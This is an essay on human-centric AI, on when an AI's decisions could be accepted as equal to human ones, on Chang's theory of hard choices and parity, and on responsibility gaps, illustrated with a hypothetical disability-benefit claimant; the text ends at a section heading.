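# Human-centric AI and when society could accept AI decisions as equal to human decisions

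## What human-centric AI asks for, and four meanings of "equal to a human decision"

Human-centric AI, which some writers call human-centred AI, is the view that artificial intelligence should serve human interests, and that people should stay in charge of important decisions and answer for them. Mark Ryan (2024), in *We're only human after all*, counted 1,657 academic works that mention the phrase, all but 18 of them published since 2019. Ryan also found at least 27 universities with a laboratory or institute devoted to human-centric AI. Governments and large technology companies use the phrase too.

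Software already helps decide who gets mortgages, jobs and parole. A society that gives it a larger role has to settle whether an AI's decision deserves the same acceptance as a person's, and what someone would have to prove first. The founding documents of human-centric AI are more permissive on this question than the name suggests.

### The official statements

A High-Level Expert Group advising the European Commission wrote the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text the following April. The guidelines list seven requirements for AI, the first of which is "human agency and oversight". The others include safety, privacy, transparency and accountability. In a passage Ryan quotes, the group describes a human-centric approach as one that "strives to ensure that human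 values are central" to the way people build, use and monitor AI.

Japan's Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI also issued its principles in 2019. The council wrote that people who use AI "must judge and decide for themselves how to use it". It warned against a society that depends too heavily on AI or uses it to control behaviour. It assigned responsibility for the consequences to the "appropriate stakeholders" among those who develop, supply and use a system, "depending on the nature of the problem", which leaves open who is responsible in any particular case. The council did not rule out handing complex processes to machines, but it insisted that humans set the objectives. It wrote the principles because it wanted society to accept AI and use it properly.

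In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which it describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It revised the Recommendation in 2023 and 2024. The Recommendation lists "human-centred values" such as dignity, autonomy, fairness and privacy, and calls for safeguards to protect them, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", suited to the context. Under the Recommendation, people harmed by an AI system should get enough information to challenge its output, and somebody should be able to override or shut down a system that risks undue harm.

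The European Union then put the word into binding law with its AI Act of 2024. Under *Article 1*, in the European Commission's edition, the Act's purpose is to improve the internal market and promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The article does not define "human-centric", and the duties of oversight are elsewhere in the Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the phrase remained after the 2026 amendments.

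These passages require people to choose the purposes, keep some power to intervene, and remain responsible, but none requires a person to make every important decision. How much that leaves to a machine depends on what counts as a decision and what role people have in the process.

### Predictions, recommendations and decisions

The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) separate several kinds of output. A prediction is an estimate of something unknown from something known. A recommendation is a suggestion for action, such as a candidate to hire, which a person then evaluates. A decision is a conclusion or choice that the system itself makes, in a fully automated process that produces an outcome without human intervention. (Generated content, such as text or images, is a separate category.)

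Whether an AI makes a decision depends largely on how the office around it uses its output. For example, software that handles a disability benefit claim makes a prediction if it estimates a 30 per cent chance that the claimant will return to work within a year. It makes a recommendation if it proposes that an official refuse the claim, and a decision if the refusal is sent automatically. The software may be identical in all three cases. As the Commission puts it, recommendations that are "automatically applied" become decisions.

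When an official signs 300 proposed refusals a day without opening the files, the software is formally only making recommendations. In practice, its output settles what happens to the claimants, so it makes sense to call the result an AI decision. The signature changes that only if the official has the information, independence, authority and time to reach a different result.

Engineers and regulators describe the same arrangements in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system and can step in. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves or watches individual outputs. The Commission's expert group also used "human in command" for someone who oversees the system as a whole and decides when to use it, if at all. An agency could have a human in command and nobody in the loop. Its director might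 choose the system, read the monthly error figures and be able to switch it off, while refusals go out without anyone reading them. The expert group named in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command as ways of achieving oversight, so a system can still qualify as human-centric when individual cases are largely delegated to it.

Even then, people shape the decision. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), a paper on cognitive science and AI, states that "all AI implicates human cognition; no matter what". People chose the records the benefit software learned from and set the score below which it refuses a claim. Calling the result an "AI decision" means only that no person settles the individual claimant's case.

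### Shneiderman's stricter version, and Ryan's doubts about the "human"

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman asks for more than the official texts do. In 1997 he debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who favoured software agents that act on a user's preferences without waiting for instructions. Shneiderman wanted software that users understand and control. *Human-Centered AI*, his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, still argues for this, on the grounds of responsibility. People who rely on automation must be able to anticipate what it will do, he writes, "because they, not the machines, are responsible". If users will be blamed regardless, designers owe them a machine whose behaviour is visible and predictable, and owe everyone else a log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, from which investigators can reconstruct a failure.

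Shneiderman dislikes the phrase "human in the loop" because, to him, it suggests that engineers accept human involvement only reluctantly. His slogan is "Humans in the group; computers in the loop". He opposes all fully autonomous weapons, even where the case for autonomy in defence is strong.

He also argues that machine learning repeats the past and fails in novel situations because it lacks common sense. His example is Google Flu Trends, a project begun in 2008 to predict flu outbreaks from internet searches, which became inaccurate as people's search habits and the search engine changed. Some of his claims about machine learning's abilities are now out of date, but his argument from responsibility, the one that matters here, does not depend on them.

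Ryan thinks human-centred AI depends on an idea, "the human", that cannot support it. He read twenty texts on human-centred AI against *The Order of Things*, in which the French philosopher Michel Foucault argued that "the human", as a thing to study and define, is a recent invention that may disappear. Ryan observes that nobody seems to call their own work "machine-centred", so it is unclear whom the human-centred camp opposes. Its members also want people and machines to merge their abilities, which blurs the category they put at the centre. His most serious objection is that they treat some values as more human than others. Ranking values that way requires a fixed account of human nature, and such accounts have long cast some groups as less than human. Shneiderman has called for a "Second Copernican Revolution" that would put people at the centre of AI, but Ryan replies that Copernicus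 is usually associated with the discovery that people are not at the centre of things.

Ryan also reasonably disputes the assumption that more human control will reduce harmful bias. Much of the bias in AI systems comes from human records and design choices, so more human involvement won't necessarily help.

I think this weakens the demand for answerable people less than it weakens the talk of "human values". Holding an official to account for a wrongful refusal takes a name, a duty and a penalty, not a theory of human nature. But anyone who says that an AI should follow human values has to say whose values. *Making Sense of the Human in Human-Centered AI* (2025) offers a way forward. The paper finds that prominent texts in the field share five habits of thought, among them universalism and individualism, and it turns instead to the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, for whom human existence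 is essentially political life. On that view, citizens have to argue out among themselves which values should govern a benefit system, and engineers could not simply look them up.

### One refusal, decided twice

Suppose Joan Petrie, 52, packed boxes in a warehouse until a nerve condition made standing painful on some days and impossible on others. She claims a disability benefit that the law grants to anyone who scores 12 points on a list of everyday tasks. An official reads her form and her medical report, calls her to ask about her bad days, gives her 10 points and refuses the claim.

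Now suppose an AI takes the official's place. It receives the same form and the same report and gives her 10 points. The agency's computer then sends the refusal, in the same words, without anyone looking at it. Whether the AI's decision is equal to the official's depends on which of four things "equal" means.

It may mean equal outcomes, meaning that across all the cases the AI would handle, its decisions turn out as well as those of the human baseline (the human performance it is compared with). Petrie's case alone proves very little about this, because if she deserved 13 points, the official and the AI have made the same mistake. Averages can also mislead. If 1,000 claimants all qualify, for example, the officials might wrongly refuse 50 of them, spread evenly over every kind of illness. The AI might also wrongly refuse 50, but with 40 of those among the 100 claimants whose conditions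 come and go, as Petrie's does. The overall error rate is 5 per cent either way, but the risk of a wrongful refusal for claimants like Petrie rises from 5 per cent to 40 per cent under the AI, while for the other 900 it falls to about 1 per cent. Petrie would have good reason to object, even though the agency could truthfully announce "equal accuracy".

Equal procedure concerns how the decision was made. It depends on whether the decider considered Petrie's evidence, applied the same rules it applies to everyone, and gave the reasons that actually produced the result, and on whether she could have changed the result by providing more evidence. The two refusals gave her the same points but differ in procedure, because the official asked about her bad days and the AI scored only the papers. But the AI may well consider her case more carefully than the official if it reads every page of a long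 medical history and the official has a backlog and only ten minutes. The OECD principles mostly concern this sense, since they call for plain information about the factors behind an output and for a way to contest it.

An AI decision has equal legal effect if it binds in the same way as a human decision. A refusal with equal effect ends the claim, starts the time limit for an appeal, and stands until somebody with authority overturns it. This depends on whom the law empowers to decide. If the statute requires an official to determine each claim, the AI's refusal may be void even though 10 points was the correct score. Parliament could fix that with one clause, without any change in the AI's accuracy.

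The last meaning is equal moral standing, which means that the AI's decision has the same claim on Petrie's acceptance as a decision by a fellow human being. The official can owe her a justification. She can resent him if he was careless, and he can be ashamed of it. People dispute whether an AI, or someone acting for it, can stand in that relation to her, and some argue that being judged by a machine offends a person's dignity. This dispute is separate from the one about error rates. Ordinary people also seem to distinguish moral standing from competence. Tahaei, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, describe earlier research on a hypothetical choice about whether to bring down a terrorist drone, which found that people may trust an AI more to be capable and a human expert more to be moral. The research doesn't show whether their moral trust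 is well placed.

A decision can satisfy almost any combination of the four senses without satisfying the rest. A careless official's refusal can be wrong and still have full legal effect. An AI could refuse Petrie correctly, after full consideration and with statutory backing, and she could still complain that no one had dealt with her. Many arguments about AI decisions go nowhere for this reason. One side cites accuracy figures, the other replies that a machine cannot answer to anybody, and both may be correct.

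### What the word "until" concedes

One widely appealing position is that people must answer for hard decisions until the makers of an AI have shown that they can manage its value bias. An AI has value bias when its choices systematically depart from the human values it ought to follow.

Anyone who objects to AI decisions "until" there is proof concedes that an AI could, in principle, overcome the objection. Strictly, the word covers only what must happen before the proof arrives, but someone who tells a babysitter to stay until ten means that she may leave at ten. Those who want to delegate bear the burden of proof, and people go on answering as long as the evidence is missing. The position names only one obstacle, so if the agency shows that its AI no longer fails people with fluctuating conditions, and departs from the purposes of the benefit law in no other systematic way, this objector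 has no remaining objection to Petrie's refusal.

Such a demonstration would largely establish equal outcomes and might help establish equal procedure. It would not give the AI's decisions legal effect, because only lawmakers can do that, and it would have no bearing on moral standing.

That is why other critics say "never" where this one says "until". The two kinds of objection can be told apart by asking whether they would still apply to an AI with no value bias. Shneiderman's would. He rejects the idea that autonomous machines can replace "any meaningful notion" of human responsibility, and he sets no time limit on that objection. *AI in society and culture* (Feher and Zelenkauskaite, 2020) contains a milder version of this idea. It reviewed 432 academic sources and sorted the decisions found there into those that AI drives, those that people make but could hand over, and those that people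 keep to preserve social and cultural values. Ethical and emotional decisions fall into the last group. The review describes what researchers had written, and Feher and Zelenkauskaite admit that the borders between the groups are sometimes blurred, so it cannot show that people should always keep the decisions in the last group.

Both positions have a strong argument behind them. Officials wrongly refuse people too. If an AI would do so less often, insisting on a human decider would leave some disabled people without money they are entitled to, and anyone who defends the permanent objection has to be willing to tell them that. The reply is that the state's power over Petrie is tolerable only if whoever uses it must answer to her. Greater accuracy would leave fewer people with a grievance, but it would not give them anyone to take it to.

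A position between the two is possible, because answering for a decision is different from making it. A minister answers for thousands of refusals she never saw. Someone could hold that people must always answer for what happens to Petrie and still let the AI decide her claim, provided that people really do answer for it.

Ryan's criticism also raises a problem for the conditional position. If Ryan is right that values keep changing and aren't grounded in a fixed human nature, then nobody can show once and for all that an AI is biased towards human values, and an objection that was meant to be temporary might become permanent. A weaker requirement would be more sensible. An agency could test its AI against the values in the benefit statute, as appeal tribunals currently apply them, and test it again whenever the law or the claimants change. Acceptance would then depend on the AI continuing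 to pass these tests.

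## What makes a decision hard, and whether a human must make it

People who want to keep hard decisions for humans rarely say what makes a decision hard. It may be hard because a lot depends on it, whoever makes it lacks information, two values conflict, or none of the options is best. Joan Petrie's benefit claim is hard in the first two ways, because her income depends on it and nobody has recorded how often she is unable to stand. But the law sets the threshold at 12 points, so someone who knew everything about her condition and read the rules correctly could work out the right answer.

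High stakes are a poor guide to who should decide. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, points out that people already let software trade stocks, drive cars and judge who is eligible for a loan. If Petrie would lose her home after being wrongly refused a loan, she has good reason to want whichever decider makes fewer wrong refusals, and that may be the machine. The machine may also be the better choice when information is missing, since such decisions favour whoever gathers and interprets the evidence best.

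Kozlovski also rejects the idea that personal decisions belong to people and impersonal ones to machines. If a machine could identify the ideal job for someone, it would be absurd to ignore its answer because the choice is personal. And some impersonal questions may have no correct answer, such as whether scarce health care should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit most.

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Bryce Goodman (2021) distinguishes big choices from hard ones. Marrying the person you love is a big choice but not necessarily a hard one, and even a small choice, such as whether to holiday in Italy or Ethiopia, may be hard. A choice between conflicting values can also be easy, since nobody struggles to say that a lifetime's achievement matters more than a slice of apple pie. Hard choices are those in which no option is best, and the best-known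 argument for keeping humans in charge of them comes from Ruth Chang, the professor of jurisprudence at Oxford.

### Two careers and a small raise

Suppose a graduate can become a lawyer or a philosopher. Law offers her financial security and philosophy offers intellectual excitement. Chang, in *Hard Choices* (2017), argues that the two careers may be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Her "small improvement argument" holds one standard fixed throughout, in this case how good the career would be for this graduate, all things considered. It then runs as follows:

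1. The graduate judges that neither career is better for her than the other.
2. The law firm raises its offer from £60,000 to £61,000. Law with the raise is better than law without it.
3. The raise doesn't settle the matter. She still does not judge law to be better than philosophy.
4. If the original careers had been equally good, the raise would have settled it, because anything better than one of two equal things is also better than the other. So they were not equally good.
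5. The original law career was therefore neither better than philosophy, nor worse, nor equally good.

Philosophers have used versions of this argument since the 1970s, often to conclude that such options cannot be compared. Chang concludes instead that they are related in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". Two options are on a par when they are in the same neighbourhood of value but very different in kind. For example, two essays might both deserve a B, one for its originality and the other for its care.

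She explains the four possibilities by asking whether there is any difference in value between the options, whether it favours one of them, and whether it is greater than zero.

| How the options compare | Does the difference favour one? | Is it greater than zero? | What a person should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Yes | Choose it |
| Equally good | No | No | Pick either |
| On a par | No | Yes | Commit to one, or drift into one |
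| Incomparable | No difference exists | No difference exists | "Plump" for one, without guidance from reason |

The argument depends mostly on its third step. A sceptic could object that the graduate is bad at noticing small differences, and that the £1,000 did make one option better without her realising it. Chang answers with a case in which the chooser can hardly be wrong, because she has all the information there is about what tastes better to her. She tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream definitely improves the pie, but she still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. Chang also cites experiments suggesting that people do make such judgements, although the experiments can't show that the judgements are correct.

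### When a coin will do

Parity is easy to confuse with uncertainty. Better forecasts would help the graduate if she didn't know whether she would pass the bar exam, but if the careers are on a par, even knowing exactly how both lives would go wouldn't help her choose.

The careers can still be compared. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, retell Chang's argument for this, which uses a hopeless composer called Talentlessi. Michelangelo was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so sculptors can be compared with composers, and Michelangelo with Mozart. In the same way, a sufficiently miserable job in law would clearly be worse than philosophy.

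Vagueness is a stronger competing explanation. "Better" may be vague, like "tall", in which case there is no fact about which career is better until someone defines the word more precisely.

What makes a decision hard affects whether a person may settle it by tossing a coin. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang holds that a coin toss is always "intrinsically" permissible under uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, meaning that it is permissible because of how the options relate and not because the chooser is in a hurry. Choosing under deep uncertainty is like choosing between two black boxes, reason cannot settle a choice between incomparable options, and a person may make a vague word precise in whichever way she likes. When options are on a par, Chang says, a coin toss is never intrinsically permissible.

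Her claim about uncertainty looks too broad. A doctor who thinks one drug has a 70 per cent chance of working and another has a 40 per cent chance is uncertain, but should not choose between them by tossing a coin. The claim is plausible only when the evidence is evenly balanced or missing.

According to Chang, the graduate should commit. Until now all her reasons came from facts about the careers, and those reasons don't settle the choice. But she can put her will behind the intellectual excitement of philosophy, which gives her a new reason to pursue it. She may then have most reason to become a philosopher, while someone in the same position who commits to security has most reason to become a lawyer. Unlike a promise, a commitment doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, and she can withdraw it later. It creates a reason only when the other reasons are on a par, so nobody can will herself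 a reason to murder someone.

She could also drift, taking the law job because it is the easiest option or would please her parents. Chang considers drifting rational too, although she remarks that "law schools are populated with drifters".

This concession weakens the case against letting an AI choose. A graduate who asks a chatbot and goes along with its answer is drifting, so by Chang's account the graduate has done nothing irrational. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she compared such reliance to letting well-meaning parents run your life. Their choices may be perfectly good, but you become their version of yourself. Kozlovski similarly says that in hard choices people are authors, not detectives.

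The loss would not appear in any comparison of outcomes. If two careers are on a par, an AI that picks either has made no mistake, so it could pass every test of accuracy while its users gave up deciding who to be. This objection is serious for careers and marriages but much weaker for toasters, although Chang says that choosing between toasters can also be hard.

### Goodman's limit

Goodman accepts that AI should take over many decisions that people now make, but he thinks parity means it can never make some of them. Machine learning requires an "objective function", which reduces everything good and bad about a result to a single score that the software is trained to improve.

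Suppose an AI chooses careers by such a score. Let *u*(L) be its score for law, *u*(P) for philosophy and *u*(L+) for law with the raise. One number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another. Neither career is better, so *u*(L) = *u*(P). The raise is an improvement, so *u*(L+) > *u*(L). Therefore *u*(L+) > *u*(P), and the AI has to rank the better-paid law job above philosophy. The graduate denied that ranking, so no set of numbers can fit all three of her judgements.

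Goodman uses this against a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants machines to learn what people value by observing their choices. If the graduate picks philosophy, such a machine infers that she valued it at least as much as law. But she may have found the two on a par and then committed to philosophy, in which case there was no ranking for the machine to discover.

Goodman extends the argument to the design of AI. An engineer who wants a hiring tool to treat men and women fairly has more than twenty mathematical definitions of fairness to choose from. Goodman cites a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that several attractive fairness conditions generally can't all be met at once. He concludes that some definitions are on a par, that only people can commit to one, and that handing such a choice to an AI would be "unconscionable".

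The proof shows only that a tool can't satisfy every definition. One definition may still be better than the others in a particular setting. The argument about scores also has a gap. An objective function scores the software's answers, and "these options are on a par" could be one of those answers. Engineers could collect thousands of pairs of options that people had labelled "better", "worse", "equal" or "on a par", and train a system to predict the labels. The training score would be a single number, but the system would not have to rank every pair.

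Laitinen and Sahlgren explain why this would be difficult. Parity doesn't carry over from one pair of options to the next. For example, a law job may be on a par with a philosophy job, and the philosophy job with a better-paid law job, but the two law jobs are not on a par with each other. A system therefore can't work out parity by scoring each option separately, and needs complicated data about pairs of options. This is a difficult engineering problem, but not a limit on AI in principle. Goodman's limit applies to machines that choose by one overall score.

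### Machines that hand the choice back

Chang herself doesn't think that parity rules out decision-making machines. Some technologists want to ban software that replaces human deciders rather than informing them. She rejects a ban because no government could enforce it worldwide and because such software is already in use, choosing the news people read and deciding who qualifies for a mortgage. These are good reasons to expect a ban to fail, but they don't show that a person refused a mortgage by software has no grounds for complaint.

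Her alternative is to build machines that recognise a hard choice and pass it to a person. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project to do this. The project has a government-backed AI safety grant, and its team includes the roboticist Nick Hawes and the logician Kit Fine. Recruitment is one of its test cases. Suppose a firm's software finds that one applicant is more productive, another is more reliable, and the two are on a par. The software would flag the choice to the hiring committee, which would decide what matters most to the firm. If it committed to reliability, the software would take that into account in later cases. The project was to last a year and use simplified "toy" models, so it could at most show that the idea works on a small scale.

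The software could not skip this step by predicting what the committee would say. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports Chang's argument, from a talk in February 2025, that even if a machine forecasts a commitment correctly, its values will differ from the humans' values if nobody actually makes that commitment. Here, the software would favour reliable applicants while the committee still had no view.

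This affects the position that people should answer for hard decisions "until" an AI's makers can manage its value bias. According to Cherwell, forcing a ranking on options that are on a par is itself a distortion of value. An AI without that bias would return the hard choices to people and decide the rest. On Chang's view, then, the proof that the conditional objector asks for could justify delegating many decisions, including some with very high stakes, but never the hard choices.

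### Why that is often impractical

Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees that some options are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to each other, but calls them "incommensurable" and doesn't rely on Chang's theory of commitment. Wang argues that current AI agents can't identify such options and couldn't resolve the choice between them if they did.

The identification problem comes from how AI agents handle competing aims. A self-driving car typically scores each possible path on safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then adds the weighted scores and takes the path with the best total. This comparison always produces a winner or a tie. Engineers tune the weights until the car drives well, but they don't claim that the weights express the right moral balance between one person's risk and another's delay.

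The main alternative is to list every option that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Researchers did this for allocating donated livers in the United States. They simulated hundreds of policies, discarded those that were worse in every respect, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. But such a list doesn't separate hard choices from easy ones. As Wang points out, it could contain both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because the cake is better in one respect.

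Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can say that a choice is hard and explain why. Wang replies that they are playing the part of a decider by predicting text, not weighing aims of their own. Wang adds that no study has shown that they can tell incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones. Whether a model weighs aims of its own matters less to the people affected than to decision theorists, because if an office automatically carries out whatever the model recommends, that is an AI decision either way.

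Failing to identify hard choices causes practical problems. If experts agree that there is no exact exchange rate between efficiency and fairness, engineers have no correct set of weights to give an AI. Records of human choices won't supply one either. Someone who went to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon, picked it at random, or talked herself into it, and the booking looks the same in each case.

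Wang nevertheless doubts that keeping a human in the loop is a general solution. A self-driving car may face many hard choices about how to distribute risk on a single journey, and handing each one to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and could cause a crash. Wang thinks the same is probably true of algorithmic trading and of some medical and military uses, and so asks for special attention to hard choices mainly where decisions are neither very frequent nor very fast. Hiring committees and benefits offices, for example, have time to involve a human.

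Wang also sketches a machine that could recognise hard choices by ranking the options under several sets of weights and checking whether the rankings match. Suppose it scores law 8 for security and 4 for excitement, and philosophy 4 for security and 8 for excitement. If security counts for 55 per cent and excitement for 45, law leads by 6.2 to 5.8. Reversing the weights puts philosophy ahead by the same margin. Because the rankings differ, the machine reports a hard choice. If a small raise lifts law's security score to 8.2, the rankings still differ, as they should under the small-improvement argument. If the score rises to 9, law leads under both sets of weights and the choice is easy.

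Wang hasn't tested the design. In this example the choice stops being hard between 8.88 and 8.89, which is awkward because nobody's values are that precise. Someone would also have to set the range of acceptable weights, which raises the question of whose values the AI should follow.

Even a machine that recognised a hard choice would face the resolution problem. Wang defines resolving a hard choice as going from having no preference to having one through deliberation. People do this by reconsidering what they want. Some AI systems can adjust their own goals a little, but only within a framework that humans designed for human purposes. That leaves three options: ask a person, pick at random, or build an AI with enough autonomy to change its own aims. Wang gives no final verdict on the third. Such an AI might be useful when there is no time to ask a person and a random pick would be wrong,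 but its aims could also move away from ours and it could become harder to understand.

### Is it parity, or only vagueness?

Laitinen and Sahlgren describe a rival account of the puzzle by the philosopher John Broome. He compares Stonehenge with a row of churches, ordered from the most impressive to the least. Churches at one end are more impressive than Stonehenge, and those at the other end are less impressive. Between them is a zone where it is indeterminate whether the church or Stonehenge is more impressive. A slightly taller spire won't move a church out of this zone, so vagueness can explain why small improvements don't settle hard choices, without any fourth relation.

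Chang replies that if a choice were merely indeterminate, it would always be rational to settle it arbitrarily, and that this misses what makes it hard. But her reply depends on her view of coin tosses, which not all her critics share. Wang thinks it is entirely appropriate to pick arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona. Some philosophers hold that hard choices are hard only because we are ignorant. Since philosophers still dispute whether parity exists, parity alone is a weak reason to say that an AI may never make a certain kind of decision.

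Whether a choice is hard because of vagueness or because the options are on a par, a machine that scores two applicants 71.3 and 71.2 and ranks the first higher relies on precision that doesn't exist. But the remedy differs. If the problem is vagueness, the machine only has to detect that the comparison is vague, and it may then toss a coin, an option that Laitinen and Sahlgren think is worth a closer look. If the options are on a par, Chang would want a person to step in.

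### Committing on someone else's behalf

The graduate's choice is about her own life, but most decisions that governments might delegate are about other people. Chang believes her theory covers these too, and wrote in the New Statesman (2021) that "even government policies" can be on a par. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), observe that Chang developed the idea for a single agent or authority. They apply it to groups with different interests, where people struggle for power over how to resolve the choice.

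Suppose the benefits agency has money for one more grant. Petrie has asked for a powered chair, and a man of 24 has asked for a course to train him for desk work. The two claims are on a par. An official commits to employment over mobility and funds the course. The graduate who commits to philosophy creates a reason for herself, but it is much less clear how the official's act of will creates a reason for Petrie to accept going without a chair. If a colleague who had committed to mobility had made the decision, Petrie would have got the chair.

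A coin toss looks better here than it did for careers, because it gives both claimants the same chance and keeps the official's personal leanings out of the decision. Wang notes that random selection may be fairer as well as cheaper. Chang could answer that fairness between claimants is an extrinsic reason for tossing the coin, but that distinction is unlikely to matter to Petrie. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that it is sometimes good when nobody is responsible for a machine's choice.

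The agency could also commit by publishing a rule that training comes before equipment. People could then argue about the rule and vote out the ministers who made it, and software could apply it to everyone alike. Laitinen and Sahlgren warn that a programmed commitment creates new hard choices elsewhere. Under the new rule, the agency might find a training course on a par with a much better chair. Somebody would have to revisit the rule from time to time, but no human would have to decide each case. The argument from parity therefore supports a human decider much more strongly when people choose for themselves than when an official chooses for them.

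A machine might still be able to commit to a choice. Laitinen and Sahlgren say that robots can't, because they have no will of their own and no personal authority. Wang thinks it is too early to say that AI agents will never be as autonomous as people. The fact that humans design an AI's aims doesn't by itself rule out autonomy, since people also get many of their values from parents and teachers.

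But a machine with a will of its own would still commit only itself. Lawmakers might give it an official's authority over a grants budget, but they could not let it commit to philosophy on the graduate's behalf, because no other person can do that either.

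## Who is responsible when an AI decides

If an AI decided benefit claims, a minister could still answer for the refusals, as she does when officials decide. Some philosophers doubt that this would be fair. They argue that when a machine learns for itself, there may be nobody who deserves the blame for what it does, and they call this a responsibility gap.

Matthias (2004) first made this argument in *The responsibility gap*. Normally, he writes, a machine's operator is responsible for the results if it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this division because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that keeps adapting to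 the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, and a system that learns by trial and error is bound to make some errors.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the argument to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and somebody has to decide whom to try for the crime. The designers built it to make choices they could not predict, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The officer who sent it did not choose the target. A court cannot punish the aircraft either, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

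Taken together, the argument runs:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if she had enough control over what happened and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody has enough control over the particular outputs of a learning system, or enough foresight of them.
3. The machine cannot be blamed either.
4. There is no one else to blame.
5. So when such a system does harm, nobody can fairly be blamed for it.

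Matthias and Sparrow draw opposite conclusions from this. Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines, so morality and law will have to adapt. Sparrow thinks armies must not use autonomous weapons, because the least we owe an enemy is that someone can be held responsible for killing him.

Suppose an AI that decides disability claims keeps learning from the results of appeals. Few claimants who had stopped seeing their doctors have won, so the AI starts to treat a long gap between appointments as a sign of recovery. Joan Petrie hasn't seen her doctor for seven months, because he told her there was nothing left to try. The AI refuses her claim, and she loses her flat before a tribunal rules that she was entitled to the benefit. The developers had tested the software thoroughly, but that was before it learned this pattern. The agency's director saw only good error figures, and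 no official read Joan's file. They can all truthfully say they didn't know, and being angry with the software would be pointless.

### Four things Petrie might want

"Responsible" has several meanings, and blame is only one of them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which can have its own gap. In Petrie's case they would look like this:

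| Kind of responsibility | What it would give Petrie | How an AI can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame for the refusal | Everyone involved has an honest excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their part in it to her | They don't understand how the software reached its score |
| Public accountability | An agency that must justify itself to a public forum, such as a court or parliament | Programmers and contractors make the important choices out of public view |
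| Active responsibility | People who make it their business to prevent such refusals | They don't see this as their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it |

The first three concern what has already happened, while active responsibility looks ahead.

An AI decision can threaten all four, but in a benefits office the threat to public accountability is probably the most serious. Caseworkers who met claimants used to have considerable discretion. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain, digital systems have moved much of it to the people who turn the law into software and to those who select and analyse the data. Some of these people work for private firms that voters can't remove and that may refuse to disclose how their systems work. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite cases in which contractors for American welfare systems could not or would not explain their systems' mistakes. Even simple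 software that doesn't use machine learning can weaken public accountability in this way.

The gap in culpability is also older than AI. If an official had refused Petrie because of faulty guidance a committee wrote ten years earlier, there might be no culprit either. Political theorists call this "the problem of many hands". Machine learning makes it worse by adding steps that nobody can easily inspect.

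### Answering without being at fault

Strict liability is one way to avoid the argument over fault, because it makes someone pay for a harm however careful they were. A statute could require the agency to compensate everyone it wrongly refuses, and Petrie would then be paid without having to prove that anyone was negligent.

This would help her a great deal, but it settles only who pays. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a rich company may pay the compensation and carry on as before, and that liability rules don't apply to risky behaviour until somebody can prove harm. So they want strict liability to supplement the other kinds of responsibility, not replace them.

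Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, extends the idea from paying to explaining. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to dismiss this as bad luck. Kiener argues that the driver owes the parents an answer, which may be only that he did his best and failed. In Kiener's view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she fully met the obligation.

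Many people could meet this condition when an AI does harm, including its engineers, testers and users, so Kiener thinks the real difficulty is an abundance of responsible people. But if twenty people each owed Petrie part of an answer, each might refer her to the other nineteen. The agency would have to name one person to give her the whole answer. Other philosophers deny that the faultless driver is morally responsible at all, and someone could think it would be kind of him to give an explanation without thinking he owes one.

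In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. Danaher summarises his reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to a human being, then someone is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, then the demand for a culprit was misguided and there is still no gap.

The second half of the dilemma is plausible for natural disasters, since nobody thinks there is a responsibility gap when lightning destroys a house, but it is less convincing for an AI system that a government chose to use. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the disagreement to an older dispute about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude. If Petrie's resentment has no proper target, whether it reveals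 a gap or is merely a mistake depends more on that dispute than on anything about AI.

### Responsibility for switching it on

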